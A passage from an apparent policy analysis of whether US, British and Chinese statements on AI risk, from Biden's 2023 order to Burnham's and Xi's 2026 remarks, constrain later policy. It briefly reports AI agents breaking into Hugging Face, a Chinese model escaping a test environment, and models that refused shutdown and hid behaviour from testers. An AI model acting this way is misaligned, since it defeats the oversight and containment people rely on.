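An American executive order is a weaker promise than a treaty, because any later president can cancel it with a signature. Joe Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies to tell the government when they were training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No company was known to have used that much computing on a model at the time. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up an institute to test advanced models.

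The timing was useful because it let the US government arrive at a British summit having already acted. But Biden also seems to have been worried. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing" about it. He added that governments should question whether safety rules requested by large companies would mainly protect those companies from competitors.

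Revoking Biden's order on AI had no obvious political consequences for Trump. Congress did not vote on the revocation, and opponents had little basis for a lawsuit because presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed under Biden to let the government test their models, kept cooperating. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed down, but people could hold that view without knowing that Biden had signed an order.

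Trump's repeal of Biden's order is weak evidence against the claim that such statements constrain later policy, because Trump had never endorsed the order. The Republican platform of July 2024 called it dangerous and promised to repeal it, so keeping it would have broken his own promise. If he had kept it because critics quoted Biden at him, that would have been remarkable evidence that statements constrain policy, but both sides of the argument would have predicted the repeal. Nobody can know whether the order would have constrained Biden in a second term, or Harris if she had won.

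### What outlived the order

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he had it continue testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and he asked it to examine foreign models too. Trump's budget office also let federal agencies keep the chief AI officers that Biden's order had required them to appoint. The government's main technical guide to managing AI risk also remained in place, but Congress had asked for it before Biden took office.

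None of these things seems to have survived because someone cited Biden's statements. The institute's staff knew how to do work the new administration wanted, and Lutnick could justify it as a matter of security and competition with China.

The most precise part of the revoked federal order, its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, survives in state law. California's law on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than that number of operations, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Legislators needed a definition and took it from the order. The threshold now helps determine which companies have legal duties in two large states, and this did not require shaming Trump.

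Trump wanted to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 he published an action plan that could deny some federal funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, and he called for a single federal standard to replace them, as KIOS' *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) describes. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This was the clearest defeat for the administration's AI policy in 2025, but the senators were mostly defending the states' right to legislate, and Republican governors were among the ban's critics. Anthropic responded to Trump's plan by saying it shared his concern about a patchwork of state laws, but that states should be free to protect their citizens "if the federal government fails to act". This was a mild form of rhetorical action, since Trump had called for a federal standard and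 none existed.

### Trump on guardrails in 2026

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine the most advanced models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the order seems to be a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. It came more than 16 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

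On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but said "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both statements. Around the same time he told a technology conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax".

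Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the one-page accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, while the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called it a statement of principles, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

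In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argues that the accord's wording gives outsiders almost nothing to hold anyone to. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both verbs. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. This criticism is mostly right, but it omits a firmer sentence near the end of the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which says that whether or not the law requires the controls, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Mark Zuckerberg then said publicly that the leaders of every major American lab had "committed"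 to them, a statement that a customer or a senator could quote back to Meta.

The accord exposes Trump himself much less. It mentions government in only one sentence, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump cited the accord when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The group is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

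Within a week of his party's defeat in the midterms, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails". He said he was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Washington was already rejecting attempts to regulate AI through international bodies a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).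 The warning was newer, at least compared with September, but it did not commit him to anything.

### Why the language of risk came back

If earlier statements had brought this language back, we would expect somebody to have quoted them to Trump before he changed his tone, and the new commitments might resemble the old ones. If the incidents brought it back, the new wording should match what had gone wrong.

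The accord's wording supports the view that the incidents prompted it. Companies are to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and such a breach is what happened to Hugging Face. Enforcement supports the same view. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Baker Botts, connects the growing pressure from federal agencies with the summer's breaches.

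But incidents cannot be the whole explanation. Trump made his most dismissive remarks in September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which was well known in Washington by then. He had also signed the order on examining models in June, before the attack. The more likely cause of that order was models' growing ability to find and exploit software flaws, which had led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos in April.

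Politics explains some of what the incidents do not. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) describes AI as a liability for Trump before the midterms, because many voters opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs. By late September the heads of the leading companies were also publicly asking for some kind of oversight, so an accord with them carried little political risk for him. He made his remark about guardrails days after his party lost Congress, and more than three months after the Hugging Face attack. The simplest reading is that it was an opening position for negotiating with the people who would soon control the congressional committees.

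There is one piece of evidence that earlier statements influenced later policy. The 2026 accord resembles the voluntary commitments that companies gave Biden's government in 2023, although those were more detailed. Five of the six companies that signed the accord had also made commitments in 2023. They already had safety teams and a stock of acceptable phrases, so they could agree on a page of text quickly. The old commitments probably made the new ones easier to write, but this influence didn't constrain Trump, since it helped him get something he wanted at short notice.

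### Who quoted the administration's words

In February 2024, as a candidate, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". As president he has called the danger a hoax, but examples of legislators, states or courts holding him to his own words on AI risk are scarce. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said in September that Trump had "nodded off" at the wheel. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him unserious about the risks after the accord. Both criticized his policy and character without relying on anything he had promised.

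Journalists noticed the contradiction. *'China has no guardrails'*, in the Financial Express, set his November remark beside his "hoax" remark of September. But he had moved towards caution, and anyone who wanted more safeguards was unlikely to punish him for that.

The closest example in court began in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and also to compel the company's help under the same defence production law that Biden had used. Amodei replied that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by treating his company as a danger and its model as essential. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, mainly because it looked like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. The dispute shows that an inconsistent official position can help a legal opponent, but it concerned how the military could use a model, not a statement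 on AI risk.

One reason for the limited result may be that Trump contradicts himself so often that another contradiction attracts little attention. His allies also tend to attack the motives of anyone who warns about AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they wanted to, but to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Vance made the same argument in Paris, and it is a good defence because the warnings came largely from people who sell AI.

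Trump may have left himself more exposed when, in a 14 September post dismissing the warnings, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. If another agent does serious damage, someone will presumably ask why he did not use that power. The Super Intelligence Force is already considering how existing liability laws apply.

### Labour's pledge

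Britain offers a stronger test, because the same party made the commitment and then dropped it. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and set up an AI Safety Institute to test models instead. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could not plausibly blame Parliament for its failure to keep the promise.

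That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the promise in softer words. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the speech listed no AI bill. By February 2025 newspapers were reporting that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration, and the institute became the AI Security Institute that month. In mid-2025 ministers began to talk of a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. A larger bill takes longer to write, so this let them promise more while postponing all of it. The bill never came, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that members of the House of Lords have since complained about the missing "comprehensive AI legislation" that Keir Starmer's government had promised.

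The government's reluctance to carry out the pledge is fairly well documented. Ministers wanted investment from American technology companies and good relations with Washington. The pledge may have been sincere in 2024. Nothing in the record shows that its drafters intended to drop it, and a promise aimed at a handful of mostly foreign companies was easy to make in opposition.

*Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen's article in the left-wing Labour magazine *Chartist*, quotes the manifesto pledge and urges Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, to return to it. Hansen slightly overstates the pledge by calling it a promise of a comprehensive bill, which suggests that people can enlarge a commitment when they cite it. In November, campaign groups reminded Burnham of his more recent statement to the Labour conference that he would be "clear-eyed" about the risks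 of AI, and asked him to turn it into law.

Others who wanted a bill mainly cited the dangers of AI. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for immediate action because AI was already harming people's rights to privacy, equality and an effective remedy. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also called for a single regulator with the power to enforce the rules. Separately, he introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill followed the summer's incidents with AI agents. Bills without government support, like this one, rarely become law.

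Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, argued that governments must step in whether or not the AI companies' warnings were genuine. This sidesteps the argument Sacks and Vance rely on, because the motive for a warning matters little if the warning may be accurate.

Unlike the campaigners, the committee was entitled to a government response within two months. A spokesperson had said in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The formal response came on 20 November, a few days late. Ministers promised to keep the current rules under review but did not commit to a bill, a new oversight body or a legal footing for the AI Security Institute, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports. The procedure therefore made the government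 explain its policy without changing it.

The political consequences so far have been modest. Ministers have faced some awkward questions, and some of their own MPs and peers are annoyed. AI seems to have played little part in Starmer's fall, since Burnham treated it as a side issue when he took over. By convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a bill that the governing party promised in its election manifesto. This makes it easier for a willing government to keep its pledge but does not pressure an unwilling one to do so.

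### Burnham changes his tone

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could improve themselves without human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* he calls on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent testing, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

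Commentators mostly attributed Burnham's concern about AI risk to recent events. The previous weekend, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Earlier in the month, Britain's cyber security agency had warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its essential services within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute had also sent the prime minister a letter about the growing risks. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". None of the commentators in that article mentions the manifesto.

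The letter complicates the contrast between events and earlier statements. A Conservative government set up the institute in 2023 because it had said that somebody independent of the companies should test their models, and Labour kept it. Three years later, its staff were able to tell Burnham, a prime minister with little interest in the subject, that he should worry about it, and they seem to have persuaded him. This is the best example in either country of an earlier statement affecting later policy. It worked through experts whom he would not otherwise have employed, not through entrapment, since nobody accused him of inconsistency.

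Burnham's new position still falls short of what Labour promised in 2024. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when the committee asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international agreement should come first, and that the government has no timetable for legislation. This is a better excuse than ministers had before, because AI companies operate across borders and rules in one country might achieve little. It is also very convenient, because eleven days earlier Trump had said that the United States, a G20 member, would not allow any form of global regulation. Burnham may get a voluntary compact, but if he waits for common binding rules before introducing any in Britain, he could wait for as long as Trump is president.

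One recent step moves towards the 2024 pledge. In October the government proposed a new clause in a cyber security bill already before Parliament. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could leave these powers unused, and Burnham concedes that the bill does not fully deal with AI, but the clause could still lead to binding rules for the companies targeted in the manifesto. The pledge may have contributed, but the summer's incidents and the availability of a suitable bill explain the clause at least as well. The government did not advertise it, and ministers who felt under pressure to show that they had kept a promise would probably have publicised it more.

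### The statements on the scale of constraint

| Statement | Position in early December 2026 | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump revoked it and was proud of doing so | 1, no constraint |
| Biden's testing institute, 2023 | It works under a new name, on grounds of security | 4, a body survives |
| Trump's warning as a candidate, 2024 | He has since called fears of an AI takeover a hoax | 1, no constraint |
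| White House accord, 2026 | No government policy has yet come into conflict with it | Too early |
| Trump's openness to guardrails, 2026 | He has given no details | Too early |
| Sunak's testing institute, 2023 | It advises a Labour prime minister | 4, a body survives |
| Labour's pledge of binding rules, 2024 | There is no bill, and ministers have to explain why | 2, a reversal with reasons |
| Burnham's call for human control, 2026 | He hopes for a compact in November 2027 | Too early |

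The two institutes rank highest, but their survival does not prove that either government was constrained, because Trump's officials and Labour's ministers both found a use for them. A harder test would come if an institute published a finding that its government badly wanted to ignore.

Of these statements, only Labour's pledge clearly meets the first three parts of the test for constraint: the party made it, its government came to prefer something else, and people with some standing quoted it back. But so far, the only change in the government's conduct that events don't explain is that ministers have to give reasons.

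Trump could face a test in 2027, when Democratic committee chairs will be able to copy the accord's four layers into a bill almost word for word and ask him to sign what he has already called morally binding. He could correctly answer that the text says only that legislation "may make sense". But he would then have to explain why it did not make sense yet, which would be much harder after a new incident with AI agents.

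## Chinese statements on AI risk and who can invoke them

China has no opposition party that could hold Xi to his words, as Democratic committee chairs could hold Trump to his in 2027, and no court that will overrule the Party's leaders. Chinese respondents surveyed by Weiss and Dafoe also approved of vague threats that their government never carried out. If Beijing's statements on AI risk constrain it at all, those invoking them must be officials and scientists inside the system, governments that Beijing has promised to lead responsibly, or negotiators from rival countries.

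### Borrowing the leadership's words

Chinese officials use set phrases from senior Party documents to win money, staff and permission for their own projects. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how this worked with "AI+", a 2024 slogan about spreading AI through the economy. The slogan came with no action plan and no division of work among ministries. Carnegie calls it a "policy meme" that helped people across the system mobilise resources. Liaoning province, for instance, responded by aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

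An official who quotes Xi is claiming his authority for something the official already wants to do. Unlike rhetorical entrapment, this doesn't involve accusing Xi of inconsistency, which would be foolish. Quoting him can still have an effect, because a rival ministry that objects to the project has to argue against the leadership's own words.

But people can find a leadership phrase to support most positions. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, drafted rules that would have made AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. Scholars and companies pushed back, and the final version in July was much softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a maxim often used in Party circles. Other scholars have since used a growth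 slogan, AI+, to argue for safety, saying that its "addition" needs a matching "subtraction" of unsafe practices.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an intelligence chief, a censor and an engineer who fears runaway models can all claim to be carrying out the same instruction. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". He worried that American models could endanger China's infrastructure.

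### One line of wording, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. The plenum's decision included a call for supervision of AI safety, and the documents below followed.

| Date | Document | Wording on safety or control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Establish an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Party instruction |
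| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | New principle of "preventing loss of control" | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a risk, and users keep the final decision | Policy document |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" | Political direction |
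| July 2026 | Plan for a standard on agent safety | Testable requirements, still to be written | Mandatory once issued |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Xi's sentence again, and a warning about AI that improves itself | Guidance |
| November 2026 | Industry pact on agents | Better safeguards and internal oversight | Voluntary |

The authorities that officials cited suggest that the path from the plenum's sentence to law was less direct than it looks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's drafters said its first version was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had presented in 2023. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that officials presented the agent guidelines as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI plus" policy.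 That policy is a programme for economic growth. The guidelines also set a goal of 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*.

The phrase about human control is older than all of these documents. In 2021, a committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and the 2023 initiative made the same call. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, repeated the phrase in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), two months after Xi had used it in Shanghai. It also said it was looking for the right answers to the four "questions of the times" Xi had posed in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), such as how to get along with thinking machines. The committee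 was showing loyalty to Xi, and perhaps protecting its own work by attaching it to his name, neither of which required anyone to behave differently.

Others did act on the framework. Four months after the first version, the same committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to apply it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in 2025. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Private lawyers also use the framework. Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* draws on Framework 2.0 to define an AI agent for companies that want to know their duties.

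The agent guidelines went further than the frameworks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains that they require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. But the lawyers on Mondaq describe the guidelines as a policy document, and much of their force will depend on later rules.

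The most important of those rules is the planned national standard on the safety of AI agents. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026), a report for a Chinese telecommunications newspaper, describes it as the world's first mandatory standard on the subject. The CAC oversees it, and China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, leads the drafting with two technical bodies. The standard will cover agents offered to the public and give regulators a legal basis for testing products and deciding which may enter the market. Yi writes that China is developing it because agents now act as well as talk, which creates new dangers, and because China wants influence over the international rules.

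In mid-September 2026, more than two years after the plenum, the drafters were still at work. Under a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026, the state is to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the wording is very general. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August that Beijing was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. In November a state research academy and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent issued a pact on AI agents, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes as self-regulatory. Four of its eight measures concern connecting agents, making them compatible and spreading their use.

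The wording on loss of control has shaped guidance and started work on one mandatory standard, but even this modest result has other possible explanations. Companies were selling agents to the public by early 2026, and regulators would have needed rules for them whatever the plenum had said. Carnegie also finds a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. They have felt stronger since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in early 2025, although a weak economy gives them a reason to loosen control.

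### Whose safety

Sceptics think foreigners misread the word "safety" in Chinese statements on AI. In 2025 the China Media Project examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China had issued in the name of AI safety that March. The standards require developers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month, and to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

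The project also tested approved chatbots for the standard's likely effects. It asked them to name Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and replied with statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a public pledge on AI safety in December 2024 had helped to write the standard. On this view, the companies know what their government means by safety, and the language about catastrophe is meant for foreigners.

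This is a strong argument about priorities. A company cannot legally launch a chatbot in China until it has registered the chatbot with the CAC and met these requirements, but no comparable barrier yet exists for a model that might escape its developers' control. The tests are weaker evidence of whether officials also worry about loss of control, since a government that wants obedient chatbots can have that worry for much the same reason.

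Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, agrees that "AI safety" mostly used to mean political security, but he told Colville in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) that the meaning had begun to change. He noted that the plenum put its sentence on AI in a section about public safety, and that official explanations grouped it with large industrial accidents. He also pointed to scientists with access to the leadership. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned loudly about AI and received a personal letter from Xi. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, has spoken about safety more often since. But Sheehan called this evidence circumstantial, because outsiders don't know what Yao has told Xi or whether Xi agreed.

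Sheehan and Singer offer some evidence that the safety language is not mainly for show abroad. The standards committee released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly. A document meant for foreigners would have had a better audience at the UN, where China instead launched a plan for spreading AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mostly a guide for Chinese ministries and companies. An official commentary did say that such work would win international trust, but the framework can serve both purposes.

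New institutions are the other part of the reply. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a method for managing the risks of the most advanced models, and test results for Chinese and foreign ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI institute. (Sunak's decision to found that institute has therefore had some effect in Shanghai, which he can hardly have planned.)

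AI Frontiers gives a less favourable account of what followed the plenum's call. In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association was launched on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. It was a network of existing organisations, not the government institute for testing advanced models that many observers had expected. Its leaders were eminent and included Yao, but it had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its main job was to speak for China abroad. None of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. DeepSeek signed the domestic pledge in December 2024 but was not among those that renewed it in 2025.

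Local officials hurried to act on AI+, a vague slogan about growth, because their careers depend partly on growth. The plenum's phrase on safety was no vaguer, but fewer people had a reason to use it. Phrases from central leaders seem to have the most effect when people at lower levels already stand to benefit from them. More people may now have a reason to invoke the safety phrase, because standards bodies, testing laboratories and a state phone company are building up their own safety work and have projects to defend.

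### "Fear-mongering"

On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's call to slow AI development. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The same day, the standards committee released Framework 3.0. Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast and in what direction it develops. The document also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their behaviour from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems.

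A critic could fairly ask why this is prudence in a Chinese document but fear-mongering in an American essay. Beijing could reasonably answer that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A government could be terrified of AI and still reject a warning combined with those restrictions. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to CNA's version of the Reuters report on China's preparations (2026). A foreign negotiator could one day use that objection, because a government that complains of being left out will find it harder to refuse an invitation.

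But Beijing had never promised to slow down, so it was not breaking its word. Framework 3.0 makes innovation the first priority, and safety measures are supposed to support it. The next day, another reporter asked how China assessed the risks of AI, and Guo cited the new framework as proof that his government took them seriously, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suspected that governments use human rights treaties as cover in much the same way.

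The framework's list of risks to AI safety includes "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This protects China in another way, because an American who quotes the framework to demand safer Chinese models can expect Chinese officials to quote it in reply to demand chips.

### Partners and rivals

China's promises to developing countries are much more precise than its promises about risk. In July 2026 Xi offered them 5,000 places in AI training over five years, new cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). A government such as Kenya's or Indonesia's can count the training places and complain if China doesn't provide them. It has little reason to complain that China lacks a law on runaway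 AI, and might lose some training places by doing so.

In the same speech, Xi paired his call for human control with a call to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, meaning measures such as American chip controls. He has described responsible leadership to his partners as mostly openness and access. Foreign partners can hold Beijing to that promise, but they would have to reinterpret it before it constrained how China builds its most advanced models.

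Negotiators from rival countries have more interest in the subject, and they have a statement and an incident to cite. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report (2026). A few weeks earlier Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. An American or British official could point to both and ask what the CAC had done about Kimi K3. After Wang's remark, Beijing could not easily reply that such escapes are unimportant or none of its business.

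### The 2018 position on autonomous weapons

China has already supported a ban that would forbid very little. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, its delegation said it wanted a short treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners were pleased, since no other major military power had gone so far. The delegation then explained that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop and make the weapons.

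The definition was in a paper that China had submitted to the talks. It gave a fully autonomous lethal weapon five basic characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

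Hardly any army would want a weapon that meets the definition. A drone that finds and attacks tanks without human approval falls outside it if the operator can call the drone back, or if the drone attacks only tanks. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, so much of the proposed ban would have repeated existing law. The analyst Elsa Kania described China's position as strategic ambiguity and pointed out that, on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

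Beijing also ran little risk that others would accept its offer, because the Geneva talks work by consensus and the United States and Russia opposed a new treaty. China could earn some credit with campaigners and developing countries while its rivals blocked a treaty. Similarly, some of Reagan's officials had hoped that Moscow would reject the zero option.

Others have tried to use the statement, without much success. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted China among the countries that wanted to ban autonomous weapons, noting that China supported a ban only on their use. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. If anyone had cited the 2018 position in support, Beijing could have answered that a customer can switch those drones off. In 2022 China submitted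 another paper, which used much the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allowed the rest to be used under the laws of war. In December 2023 China abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 152 states supported.

The position has thus lasted for years without requiring China to give up any weapon it is known to want, though its careful definition suggests that someone in Beijing expected others to invoke it. The newer language on human control is looser, but it is more demanding in one respect, because it would apply to systems that Chinese companies build. For these, Framework 2.0 recommends emergency stops and a human decision at critical stages.

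### How far up the scale

The 2018 position and the phrase about human control have both reached step three on the scale of constraint, repeated wording, though there is no public sign that Beijing has wanted to say the opposite. The safety association could count as step four, a body created as a result of a statement, if the plenum's call led to it. The yearly framework is a weaker candidate for step four because the committee that writes it existed long before 2024. No public evidence shows the government acting against its preference because somebody quoted its statements on AI risk.

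Conflict is most likely over the rule that users keep the final decision over what their agents do. Asking people to approve an agent's actions makes it slower and less useful, and ministries are supposed to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027. Officials can quote Xi on human control to defend the rule, or the State Council on AI plus to defend the target.

Outsiders may never see that argument. Politburo discussions are secret, and when Colville asked what senior leaders understood about AI, Sheehan said "we don't really know". He also said the CAC supervises companies closely, testing their models constantly and changing its demands from week to week. A regulator could cite the framework to make a company delay a dangerous model, and neither the regulator nor the company would have a reason to announce it. A regulator could also cite it and be ignored. Historians learned what Andropov thought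 of the Moscow Helsinki Group only when his reports became public long afterward.

The final text of the agent standard will at least be public. If it keeps a firm, testable requirement that users make the final decision, someone probably defended that requirement against pressure to meet the adoption target. Readers can then check whose words the official explanation cites.

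## Joint US–China and summit statements on AI

When a government makes a joint statement with a rival, the rival can later quote it back to that government. American and Chinese leaders have made several such statements on AI since late 2024, although in some cases only one side reports what they agreed. Larger groups of governments have also made joint statements on AI at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

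### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point.

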